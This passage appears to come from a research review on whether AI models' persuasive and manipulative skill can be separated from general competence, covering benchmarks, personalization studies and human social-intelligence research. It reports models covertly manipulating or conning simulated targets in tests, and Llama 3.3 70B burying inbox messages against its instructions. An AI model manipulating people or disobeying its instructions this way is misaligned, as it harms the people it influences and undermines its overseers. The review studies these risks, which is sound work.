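where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the game had otherwise ranked all fifteen models exactly by competence. Moving these two models to the bottom would make Σ*d*² about 242.5, and the correlation would fall from 1 to 0.57. The actual figure was −0.04, so the two models' refusals cannot account for all of the gap.

Other models may have declined less openly, for example by asking politely for a donation instead of running a scam. The researchers measured indirect refusals only for False Claim, so it is unclear how common this was. It is also possible that conning a simulated persuadee takes some skill that does not grow with general competence. Of the eight tests, this one does the least to rule out a real separation between persuasive ability and general competence.

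Safety measures can change the score a lot. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* reports that in OpenAI's own results from the game, the target paid about 25% of the time before the company added safeguards and about 11% afterwards.

The MakeMeSay results are evidence against this. The test is clearly manipulative, since the model has to steer a conversation towards a secret word without revealing that it is doing so. Yet scores rose with competence, even though Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 50 games and scored zero. When the researchers excluded refusals from all the tests, average agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.34, and more than half of that rise came from leaving out this one result.

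### Manipulation in different settings

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, also found little agreement between settings. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios. In one setting, a model bargaining over a shared resource could exaggerate its need, and in another, a model selling a faulty product could mislead the buyer. When the instructions permitted manipulation, the average rank correlation across the first five settings was 0.055. The model that was most manipulative in a debate was the least manipulative as a seller.

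These rankings mostly show how often models manipulated, not how well. Only the debate directly measured whether the model changed anyone's beliefs, and there the simulated jurors' initial views mattered more than which model was arguing. The sample is also very small. With six models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard error of about 0.45.

The effect of instructions is more informative. In a game where players contribute tokens to a common pool, Grok 4 kept none of its tokens when its instructions forbade manipulation and 96% when they allowed it. The model's abilities were the same in both cases, though keeping tokens is a loose measure of manipulation.

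Models also differed in how well instructions restrained them. Zaman and colleagues gave models an email inbox to sort and a hidden incentive to bury messages on a certain topic. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never buried them, even with permission. Llama 3.3 70B buried about a fifth of them even when told never to let the topic affect how it handled a message.

### Sounding persuasive and following the rules of argument

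Sounding persuasive might also be separable from arguing well. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) looked for this separation in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, using PERSUASIO, a platform for debates under formal rules. Debaters can make six kinds of move, such as claiming something, asking why, giving reasons and conceding. The platform records what each side has committed to. A debater wins if the opponent withdraws their own opening claim or accepts the debater's.

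Thirteen computer science students and nine set-ups of three older models, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, held 192 debates on British politics. The researchers then showed short excerpts to 3,234 people, who chose which of two speakers was more persuasive. The AI set-ups took the top nine places in the readers' ranking. Under the formal rules, a student came first, students took five of the top ten places, and the student whom readers found least persuasive came tenth.

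The two rankings ordered 38% of debater pairs differently, compared with an average of 50% for unrelated rankings. But the models placed higher on average than the students under the formal rules, at 8th against about 14th.

The most elaborate set-ups split the work of writing a reply among several agents and looked up examples of political arguments. For all three models, they ranked higher with readers for sounding persuasive, but lower under the formal rules, than simpler set-ups of the same model. GPT-4o, for instance, rose from third to first with readers but fell from fourth to thirteenth under the rules.

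This could mean that a system can become more appealing without becoming better at argument. However, each model reported whether it had conceded, and it could avoid losing by not conceding even to a good point, so the formal ranking may partly reflect how readily each model conceded. Robinson and colleagues did not test whether the differences were larger than chance, and they asked readers which models sounded persuasive, not whether the readers' own views had changed.

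### What a factor analysis with people would need

Factor analysis is a statistical way to look for a few underlying abilities behind many test scores. For this question, it could treat a model's score on each test as

score = *a* × *C* + *b* × *P* + *w* × *W* + error

where *C* is the model's competence, *P* its persuasive skill and *W* its willingness. The weights *a*, *b* and *w* show how much the test depends on each. If persuasion is separable in measurement, *b* should be clearly above zero for tests of persuasion and close to zero for tests of explaining and reasoning. If *b* is close to zero everywhere, competence and willingness are enough to explain the scores.

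There is good precedent for treating willingness as a separate factor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three factors. One was strictness in refusing requests, which was almost unrelated to truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01). Strict models also tended to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. A persuasion study could include similar refusal tests. It could also use versions of the models from before safety training, though usually only developers have access to them.

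General competence would also need careful treatment, because it dominates the results of most collections of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one general factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factors researchers extract are often stand-ins for model size. A supposed persuasion factor could be one too. Kearns proposes including size in the statistical model as an influence on abilities, not as an ability itself.

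Test format can also create a false factor. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In one analysis, tests with the same scoring format agreed more than tests meant to measure the same thing. If every persuasion test were a conversation and every competence test were multiple choice, a "persuasion" factor might only show which models are good at conversation.

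The usual solution is to measure every ability by every method, a design that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. Researchers would test persuading and explaining in written texts and conversations. After each text or conversation, some participants would rate their agreement with a claim, and others would take a quiz on what they had learned.

Such a study would be very large. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* gives more than 100 models as the requirement for a valid factor analysis, and closely related models would add less information than unrelated ones. The number of participants depends on the reliability of each model's score. Dementaviciute and colleagues planned their sample sizes with the formula

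reliability = *s*ᵇ² / (*s*ᵇ² + *s*ʷ² / *n*)

where *s*ᵇ is the spread between models, *s*ʷ is the spread between results for the same model, and *n* is the number of results per model. Suppose models' true persuasive effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, while individual people's changes of view have one of 20. Reaching the researchers' target of 0.90 would take 900 people per model, or 90,000 conversations for a single test of 100 models. That is more than in the whole of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 conversation study.

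Simulated persuadees are much cheaper than real ones, but they may respond differently, and the persuader may also behave differently towards them. Akbulut and colleagues found that models used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

Testing manipulation on people also raises ethical problems. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) adapts MakeMePay for human participants, who talk with an AI instructed to manipulate them into giving up $100. The participants know the money is imaginary, so they may give it up more easily than they would their own. Researchers could instead give each participant a small real bonus, then explain the deception afterwards and repay any money they gave up.

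## Personalization and the modelling of an audience

The test about eating less meat suggests that persuasion depends partly on tailoring the message to the person. Developers might be able to remove a model's ability to do this while leaving its other abilities intact.

Personalization requires data about the person, such as their age, their party or a record of earlier conversations. The model must also infer what the person cares about, for example that a voter who mentions a mortgage and two children may worry about monthly costs, and then choose and word its arguments to suit them. Developers can withhold the data without changing the model, but inference and tailoring are abilities of the model itself, and it uses both even without prior data about the person.

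### Experiments that seem to disagree

In their 2025 conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalization. The simplest gave the model instructions that included the participant's initial rating of the political position and their written reasons for it. The second fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further facts, such as the participant's age, party and trust in AI. The third used a reward model to choose among candidate replies based on the same facts. Across all methods, personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and it never added more than 1 point. The average persuasive effect in the study was 9.4 points.

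In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a social or political question for ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of increasing agreement than a human without it. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

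*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people preferred messages that suited their personality. ChatGPT or its predecessor GPT-3 wrote the messages, such as an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". In seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, 20 of the 33 effects tested were statistically significant in the expected direction.

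### What each experiment compared

The 81.2% figure combines two differences, because the GPT-4 opponent was an AI and also had personal data. GPT-4 without the data had 21.9% higher odds than the humans, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain from the data alone is therefore

1.812 / 1.219 = 1.487

or 48.7%. The paper originally called this gain statistically significant, with a *p*-value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, fixed a calculation error that raised the value to 0.07. The interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have done nothing or may have more than doubled the odds. Salvi and colleagues now advise caution about crediting personalization for GPT-4's success.

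Personal data may also have had more to add in their experiment. They randomly assigned each participant a side to argue, so what someone wrote did not necessarily reveal what they believed. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each of three stages. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people gave their own views over seven turns on average, so their messages soon gave even a model without personal data some of their reasons.

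The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote messages on four political issues after receiving correct facts about the reader, false facts or none. The table shows the persuasive effects in points.

| Issue | Correct facts | False facts | No facts |
|---|---|---|---|
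| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On NATO, messages based on correct facts about the reader beat those based on false facts by 4.66 points, but did 2.75 points worse than messages written without any such facts. Comparing only the two personalized versions would therefore have suggested a large benefit from personalization. On average, correct facts gave no significant advantage over either alternative. Giving GPT-4 more facts did not clearly help either, as the estimated gain was 0.13 points per fact.

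Matz and colleagues mostly compared messages matched to the reader with messages written for a different kind of person. They acknowledge that their results could come from mismatched messages putting people off. Only their last study, with 297 people, used generic advertisements as the baseline. Personalized advertisements for a weekend in Rome scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale, and people said they would pay $117 more for the trip. The gains for sneakers were not significant. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for charity appeals. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both of its studies, while correctly tailored ones beat generic appeals in only one.

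Studies of personalization also measure different outcomes. Someone can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their mind, so *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the rating and the change of mind as separate outcomes. It cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one version of an advertisement, a good match with the person raised the advertisement's rating but did not significantly raise the price people would pay. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also measured ratings, and found that they depended on how well a political advertisement suited the reader's openness to experience.

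Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who worked on the personality study, argued that simple demographic facts were too crude to reveal the benefits of personalization. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that these facts strongly shape political attitudes and are the data campaigns actually have. They agreed that richer data or better methods might give a different result.

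Later reviews have not resolved whether personalization makes models more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with human persuaders, so it does not test personalized messages against generic ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls the findings conflicting and suggests that they may differ because researchers used personalization in different ways. For political persuasion, the best evidence points to a small gain. This evidence includes the 2025 conversation study, which is by far the largest. Argyle and colleagues also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Tailoring may help more in holiday advertisements, since people want different things from a trip.

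### Five days with a model that remembers

Conversations can reveal more about a person than a list of facts, so a model that remembers past conversations might have more influence. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model received summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a survey for another, and no personal information for the control group.

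Participants noticed the personalization, but it did not make them feel closer to the model or accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. Closeness grew over the five days in all three groups. After the first session, people with a personalized model were less inclined to follow its advice than the control group, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The model with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, so the instruction to personalize may alone have caused the difference.

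People did seem to reveal more when the model had memory. The number of personal disclosures per conversation rose by about 0.25 with each session, compared with 0.16 without memory. This analysis was exploratory, but the pattern could matter over months of use because each disclosure gives the model more information about the user. However, the experiment measured how people responded to advice, not to attempts to persuade them of a particular view.

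### How models represent other minds

A developer who wants to stop a model from inferring facts about the person it is talking to first needs to know how the model represents that person. One tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a particular fact from the model's internal activity. Researchers might train a probe on activity recorded while the model reads messages from people whose ages they know, then test whether it can predict other people's ages. Success would show that the activity contains information about age, but not that the model uses it. To test that, they would have to alter the activity and see whether the model's replies changed.

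Researchers have tried a similar intervention on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. In a typical test, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and Sam reads the label without looking inside. The model has to say what is in the bag and what Sam thinks is in it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that matter most for such questions. They gave each parameter a sensitivity score:

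*Fᵢ* = average of (∂*ℓ* / ∂*θᵢ*)²

Here *θᵢ* is the parameter and *ℓ* is the model's error on a theory-of-mind question. A high score means a small change to the parameter would strongly affect the answers. The researchers excluded high-scoring parameters that also mattered for predicting ordinary text, then replaced each remaining one with the average value of the untouched parameters around it. Changing as few as 0.001% of a model's parameters this way lowered its theory-of-mind score. Random changes had no such effect.

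The table shows five of the models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Theory of mind before, % | After, % | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.69 | 49.00 | 6.14 | 7.46 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 60.81 | 51.69 | 8.30 | 8.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.56 | 50.94 | 6.25 | 6.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.88 | 43.44 | 6.85 | 8.12 |
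| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.81 | 63.44 | 7.77 | 7.67 |

Llama 3 8B Instruct's theory-of-mind score fell by 9 points while its perplexity hardly changed, so it seems to have lost theory of mind without losing general language competence. However, most of the models also did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and those that lost theory of mind became worse at copying a passage accurately.

The Instruct model's individual scores also suggest that it still had the concept of a false belief after it was altered. Its score rose from 87.5% to 96% on stories like the one about Sam, but fell from 89.5% to 66.5% on versions in which the character learns what is really in the bag. The altered model seems to have missed the sentence that should have changed its answer, which looks more like poor reading than a loss of social understanding.

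Wu and colleagues give an explanation that fits this. In most of these models, the sensitive parameters help track the positions of words in a text through a method called rotary positional encoding, so changing them directs the model's attention to the wrong words. Jamba does not use this method, and its theory-of-mind score did not fall. The researchers also tried changing different proportions of the parameters and reported the result for the proportion that lowered theory-of-mind scores most, so a typical change would have had less effect.

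A more precise edit might do less harm. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* takes a step towards one by investigating how models keep track of what characters believe. But Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, found evidence that theory of mind in language models is functionally integrated with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. If so, a model that lost theory of mind might also become worse at understanding what a user means by a question.

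Current models may also use only part of what they could learn about a listener. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief in a claim after each message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their ratings. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then moved partway back.

The researchers then built a simulated listener with an explicit network of related beliefs, which it updated after each message. A language model judge scored the listener's behaviour 81.3 out of 100 for human-likeness, close to the 80.0 it gave real people. An ordinary language model playing the listener scored 64.7, and describing the network in its prompt did not improve the score (64.2). A persuader that could keep a similar record of someone's beliefs, and update it during the conversation, might gain more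 from personalization than the models in earlier experiments did, though nobody has tested this.

### A tutor and a misconception

Suppose a pupil tells an AI tutor that 0.35 is larger than 0.5. The pupil may have made a slip, or may believe that a decimal with more digits is always larger. The tutor starts out thinking that the two are equally likely. A pupil who understands decimals gets one question in ten wrong, while a pupil with the misconception always gets this kind of question wrong. After the first mistake, the probability of the misconception is

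1 / (1 + 0.1) = 91%

The tutor now needs a good second question. Asking whether 0.412 is larger than 0.35 would reveal little, because a pupil with the misconception would get it right for the wrong reason. Asking whether 0.7 is larger than 0.65 is better, because a pupil with the misconception would get it wrong. If the pupil chooses 0.65, the probability of the misconception rises to 1 / (1 + 0.1²), or 99%.

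Another pupil believes the opposite, that more digits make a decimal smaller, because thousandths are smaller than tenths. This pupil correctly says that 0.5 is larger than 0.35 but also thinks that 0.35 is larger than 0.412. A good explanation depends on what the pupil already believes, since a tutor's saying "more digits don't make a number bigger" would help the first pupil but might reinforce the second pupil's mistake.

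The tutor could do all of this without knowing the pupil's name, age or school record, but it would still need to infer what the pupil believes from an answer and choose an explanation to suit. A model persuading a voter to support a tax needs much the same ability. If the voter says the tax would hurt pensioners, the model has to work out whether the voter has misread the proposal, distrusts the government or is worried about a parent, because each calls for a different reply.

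### Withholding data, blocking inference or removing the skill

Withholding personal data and memory from the model is the easiest option, and it requires no retraining. It would be less convenient for users, and a model used as a tutor would have to rediscover a misconception it had found the week before. But it would do little to reduce persuasion. In the 2025 conversation study, the gain from personalization was 0.43 points, about 5% of the average effect of 9.4 points.

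A developer could try to stop a model from inferring traits such as political affiliation or loneliness, while still letting it work out what a pupil thinks about decimals. The model would still tutor almost as well. However, if telling a model someone's party barely makes it more persuasive, preventing it from guessing their party probably won't make it much less persuasive. Blocking inference about people's beliefs would probably weaken persuasion more, but it would also ruin the model's tutoring, which depends on working out what a pupil believes.

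Removing the skill of fitting arguments to people would do similar damage, since the tutor has to choose between explanations. It would also prevent only a limited amount of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message with GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. Replacing the conversation with a fixed message would remove 29% of the effect with GPT-4o (1 − 1/1.41) and 34% with GPT-4.5. Some of that loss would come from giving people less to read, so a model that could not respond to the individual at all would probably keep at least two-thirds of its effect.

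Personal data is still worth withholding, because doing so protects people's privacy and makes persuasion easier to monitor. Matz and colleagues point out that when every person sees a different message, an auditor can hardly reconstruct what anyone was shown. Telling people about the tailoring may not be an adequate substitute. When the researchers told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities, advertisements that matched a participant's personality worked about as well as they did without the disclosure.

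Withholding memory might matter more for a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year. Its memory could include which friends the person trusts, what they regret and which arguments have already failed to persuade them. The political experiments used short profiles and conversations of about ten minutes, and the memory experiment lasted five days, so the 5% figure may be far too low for such a long relationship.

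## Persuasive skill and verbal ability in people

If persuasion is mostly a matter of general language competence, the people who are best with words should also be the best persuaders. If it is a separate skill, some articulate people should persuade badly and some plain speakers well. Psychologists have looked for a similar split between social and verbal ability since 1920. A persuasion tournament has now measured how much people differ in their ability to change minds through text.

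### The tournament

Hackenburg and colleagues held a persuasion tournament before their 2026 contest between AI and human experts. Over three weeks, 1,154 entrants from a UK-representative sample held 9,475 text conversations with a separate group of 2,634 people. The tournament had four rounds, and the most persuasive entrants advanced each time without learning anything else about their results. The researchers then invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, where 87 of them moved people by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for random laypeople.

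The 2.5-point gap may reflect talent, but the selected group also had other advantages. They earned twice the hourly pay and about £8 in bonuses per conversation, and they had four days' notice, practice, and the chance of a prize.

A rough calculation shows how much selection alone could have added. Suppose entrants' true persuasive effects follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *τ*, and *ρ* is the reliability of their tournament scores. Picking the top tenth then raises the average effect by about

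1.75 × *τ* × √*ρ*

Hackenburg and colleagues found that individuals within each class of human persuaders differed little, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.7 points. Given that spread, selection on perfectly reliable scores would have added 1.2 points, about half the gap. But the selected laypeople had held only about 13 tournament conversations each. If changes of view have a standard deviation of 20 points across conversations, the reliability is 0.7² / (0.7² + 20²/13), or about 0.016, and the gain falls to 0.2 points.

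The 0.7 figure may be too low for laypeople. The researchers estimated a 0.09% chance that a new selected layperson would outdo the AI, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points in that group. If entrants differed that much, selection would have added about 1.2 points even with unreliable scores. Pay, practice and preparation probably explain much of the rest.

The results for the elite debaters are harder to interpret. The statistical model estimated no spread between them, so the researchers used the pooled figure instead. But fairly large differences in skill could have gone unnoticed, because each debater held about 18 conversations, and with the same 20-point variation, an individual's average would have a standard error of 4.7 points.

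As a group, the debaters were only 1.1 points more persuasive than the selected laypeople, and the two confidence intervals overlap. The debaters had competed for nine years on average and are presumably far more articulate than most people, but this seems to have helped them little. However, they had trained to win over judges in spoken debates, and some of that skill may not carry over to typed chats with strangers. Coaching did not produce a significant gain either.

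The groups differed in how many fact-checkable claims they made. Across the groups of human persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, though with so few groups this is only suggestive. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts.

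The tournament gives little sign of a large, stable talent for persuasion by text. It suggests that people persuade better when they can recall and write down relevant facts, which is close to verbal ability. A firmer answer would require giving every entrant a verbal test. If some people persuaded better than others with the same verbal score, and did so again on new topics, they would have a skill that verbal ability does not explain.

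### Early tests of social intelligence

*Intelligence and Its Uses* (Thorndike, 1920) divides intelligence into three kinds: abstract intelligence for ideas and symbols such as words and numbers, mechanical intelligence for things, and social intelligence for people. Thorndike defined social intelligence as the ability "to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls". He thought a successful politician would usually also have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man. He therefore treated honest and dishonest influence as uses of one skill, but he gave no data to support this.

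Thorndike doubted that a laboratory could measure social intelligence, because he thought it needed real people to respond to, time to adapt, and "face, voice, gesture, and mien as tools". A text conversation provides the people and the time but not the rest, so the tournament may have missed much of what he had in mind.

Other psychologists tried to measure social intelligence anyway, mostly with written tests. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test asked people to solve social problems, remember names and faces, name the emotion behind a statement and choose the best ending for a joke. Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, report that its scores correlated at up to 0.70 with verbal intelligence, meaning the two shared as much as half their variation, but did not correlate convincingly with other measures of social intelligence. Landy, in *History, Her Story*, describes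 the research from 1920 to the early 1960s as "a largely mindless empirical search" for anything that correlated with this test.

David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used intelligence tests, held that social intelligence is just general intelligence applied to social situations, according to the encyclopedia entry *Intelligence, Social*.

J. P. Guilford's group tried to keep verbal ability out of its tests of social ability by using mostly pictures. In one task, people had to pick a facial expression that matched three others, and in another they had to complete a cartoon story. Guilford's theory predicted 30 separate social abilities, and his group reported no substantial correlations with general intelligence. But when Ronald Riggio and colleagues gave four of the tests alongside a standard vocabulary test in 1991, all five loaded on the same factor in a factor analysis.

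Daniel Keating found much the same with written tests in 1978. Tests of social intelligence correlated no more with one another than with tests of academic intelligence, and they predicted peers' ratings of a person's social functioning no better than the academic tests did.

Weis and Süß suspect that the format of the tests causes part of the overlap. A written, highly structured and unfamiliar task resembles an ordinary intelligence test, whatever its subject. This makes written tests a poor guide to how people handle others face to face, but the overlap may be more relevant to chatbots, which normally communicate in writing. Persuasive skills that depend on tone of voice or the timing of a smile could be quite separate from verbal ability, but they would be of no use in text.

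### Self-reports and behaviour

Questionnaires tend to show a much clearer separation between social skill and intelligence. In a 1986 study, people's ratings of their own social skills were almost unrelated to their scores on tests of academic intelligence. But self-ratings may show how people see themselves rather than what they can do. Another study combined intelligence tests with self-ratings and peer ratings, and found three factors, one for each source. The apparent separation could therefore come from measuring social skill and intelligence in different ways.

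The same problem affects research on emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions. van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues (2017) combined 142 data sources covering 36,268 people. Self-reported emotional intelligence correlated at 0.85 with a general factor of personality, which makes it hard to distinguish from personality. The correlation was only 0.28 for tests with scored answers.

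These scored tests also overlap less with verbal ability than the early social intelligence tests did. *TIE*, which presents one such test, cites correlations of 0.31 to 0.39 with verbal intelligence in earlier studies. For the most widely used test, the MSCEIT, most of the overlap came from the part about understanding emotions. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* cites a meta-analysis that found correlations of 0.26 with verbal and 0.27 with nonverbal intelligence, though it is inconsistent about whether these figures come from scored tests or self-ratings. Correlations of 0.26 to 0.39 mean that two tests share about 7% to 15% of their variation.

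Low correlations like these could mean that emotional intelligence is largely distinct or that the tests are poor. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, found that for most questions, the people most likely to give the best answer were not those with the highest emotional intelligence. Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, have since revised the test. They treat emotional intelligence as one of several broad abilities in a standard model of intelligence, so even its leading proponents do not expect it to be independent of the others.

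Verbal ability is hard to classify as either social or non-social. *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* (Bryan and Mayer, 2021) sorts tests into those about people and those about things, and puts vocabulary and reading comprehension in a "mixed" group between the two.

Studies that observe behaviour come closer to measuring persuasion. In 1983, Martin Ford and Marie Tisak rated how people behaved in an interview, for example whether they spoke effectively and answered the questions. These ratings formed a factor separate from academic intelligence. A year later, Norman Frederiksen and colleagues had participants play a doctor interviewing a patient. The participants' performance had few substantial correlations with their intelligence test scores, and some of those were negative.

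These are the strongest signs of a separate social skill in the review by Weis and Süß, but the ratings in the first study included nonverbal behaviour, which a text conversation lacks. Handling an interview well is also different from changing someone's mind. A doctor can take an excellent medical history and still fail to persuade the patient to stop smoking.

Wong and colleagues (1995) later used Campbell and Fiske's design. They included videotaped first meetings between a man and a woman, and rated how well each person handled the meeting. The ability to read social cues correlated at 0.67 with academic intelligence, but at only 0.54 with success in the meeting. Reading people and dealing with them successfully may therefore be less alike than the single term "social intelligence" suggests.

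### Language and other minds in the brain

Brain research gives clearer evidence of separation, but between language and theory of mind, not language and persuasion. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes a set of areas, mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that responds selectively to language, whether heard or read. Other areas respond when people use theory of mind.

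In *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, Paunov, Blank and colleagues (2022) tested whether the language and theory-of-mind networks also work separately in everyday situations. They first located both networks in each of 43 people by finding the areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words (language) and the areas that respond more to stories about beliefs than to stories about physical facts (theory of mind).

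The participants then listened to recordings or watched films in a brain scanner. If activity in a network rises and falls at the same times in people who hear the same story, the network must be responding to something in the story. The table summarises the results.

| Material | Language | Beliefs and intentions | Language network | Theory-of-mind network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories and dialogues | Yes | Yes | Followed strongly | Followed strongly |
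| Silent animations and films | No | Yes | Followed less | Followed strongly |
| Factual text | Yes | No | Followed reliably | Followed weakly |

Some earlier studies found that language areas also responded to theory-of-mind tasks. Shain, Paunov and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence of theory of mind reasoning in the human language network*, found this response in 151 people who read stories about false beliefs. But the false-belief stories differed in language from the comparison stories. On a later poster, Shain, Paunov and colleagues (2023) report that linguistic features explained 84% of the effect. The effect disappeared when people watched a silent Pixar film.

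The separation between language and theory of mind starts early. Neuroscience News' *Language and Empathy Have Distinct Origins in the Developing Brain* describes a 2026 study of 42 children aged 3 to 9. In the part of the brain the researchers examined, language activated areas on the left and theory of mind activated areas on the right, with no overlap even in the youngest children. The two networks had more similar connections in adults than in children, perhaps because people learn to use the skills together.

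Language does partly overlap with social understanding, however. *The neural basis of naturalistic semantic and social cognition* notes that knowledge of meanings and reasoning about people both use the anterior temporal lobes, near the temples. Explaining a tax or a vaccine takes plenty of knowledge of meanings.

Language and theory of mind are also linked in development. Li and Leung (2024), in *The roles of language and executive function*, tested 160 Mandarin-speaking children and found that those with better language were better at reasoning about false beliefs, after accounting for age and self-control skills. An ability can thus depend on language while it develops but much less once it has matured. If the same held for a language model, training it without theory of mind might be harder than removing theory of mind afterwards.

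### Clinical cases

Brain scans show which areas are active but not whether one ability can survive without the other. Paunov and colleagues cite clinical evidence that it can. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by brain damage, can still reason about what others believe if the task uses pictures instead of words. Conversely, some autistic people have difficulty with theory of mind but intact vocabulary and grammar. These cases form a double dissociation between language and theory of mind.

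The second group, people who speak fluently but have a poor grasp of what others believe, is more relevant because it resembles the model that developers might want. The resemblance is loose, though, because vocabulary and grammar are only the formal part of language competence. Someone can speak fluently and still explain things badly, for instance by assuming the listener knows a technical term.

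These cases also do not show how well such people persuade. Someone who has trouble guessing a stranger's beliefs might still do well in a text conversation by presenting many relevant facts. The tournament suggests this is possible, since conversations in which persuaders relied on listening or the other person's values were no more persuasive than the others. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

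### Do human dissociations apply to language models?

There is good reason to doubt that abilities separate in language models as they do in people. Children learn about other people's minds from faces, actions and play as well as from words, and the relevant brain areas are already distinct by age three. A model trained on text learns about grammar, taxes and jealousy from the same sentences, all by predicting the next word. This process doesn't obviously favour separate parts for separate abilities.

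Research also suggests that pragmatics and theory of mind are more separate in people than in language models. *Pragmatics partially segregated from Theory of Mind* found almost no coordinated activity between the theory-of-mind network and brain areas involved in pragmatics when people were at rest. Tsvilodub and colleagues found signs that the two abilities are integrated in language models.

Some people may rely on language to understand others, as a model presumably must. *Role of Two Types of Syntactic Embedding in Belief Attribution in Adults* suggests that adults with Asperger syndrome may use verbal strategies to make up for difficulties with theory of mind, while other adults no longer need language for it. The evidence is indirect, but if this is right, how far language ability and theory of mind can be separated depends on how a person developed them, and a model develops both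 entirely through language.

A defender of separability can reply that the human cases only need to show that separation is possible in some system. They do show this for language and theory of mind: a person can be fluent in a language without understanding other minds. They don't establish whether the same could be true of a language model, or how a developer would produce such a model.

The human evidence separates grammar and vocabulary from understanding other people, whereas developers would want to remove persuasion and keep good explanation, which also depends on understanding other people. A tutor with perfect grammar and no sense of what others believe could state the rule for comparing decimals but would miss a pupil's misconception.

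## Conspiracy conversations with and without a rule to be truthful

Developers might not need to weaken a model's persuasion as a whole if they could make it persuasive only for true claims. The model could then still correct a pupil's misconception about decimals, but could not persuade the pupil to adopt one. Models would already do this in part if they had a truth advantage, meaning that the same persuader is more convincing for true claims than for false ones.

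### Why truth might help a persuader

True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them than false ones, and are easier to defend without contradiction. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had language models argue for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day will be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9. Models told to argue for day 5 had to explain away simple arithmetic, and they gave in to the other person in 54% of conversations.

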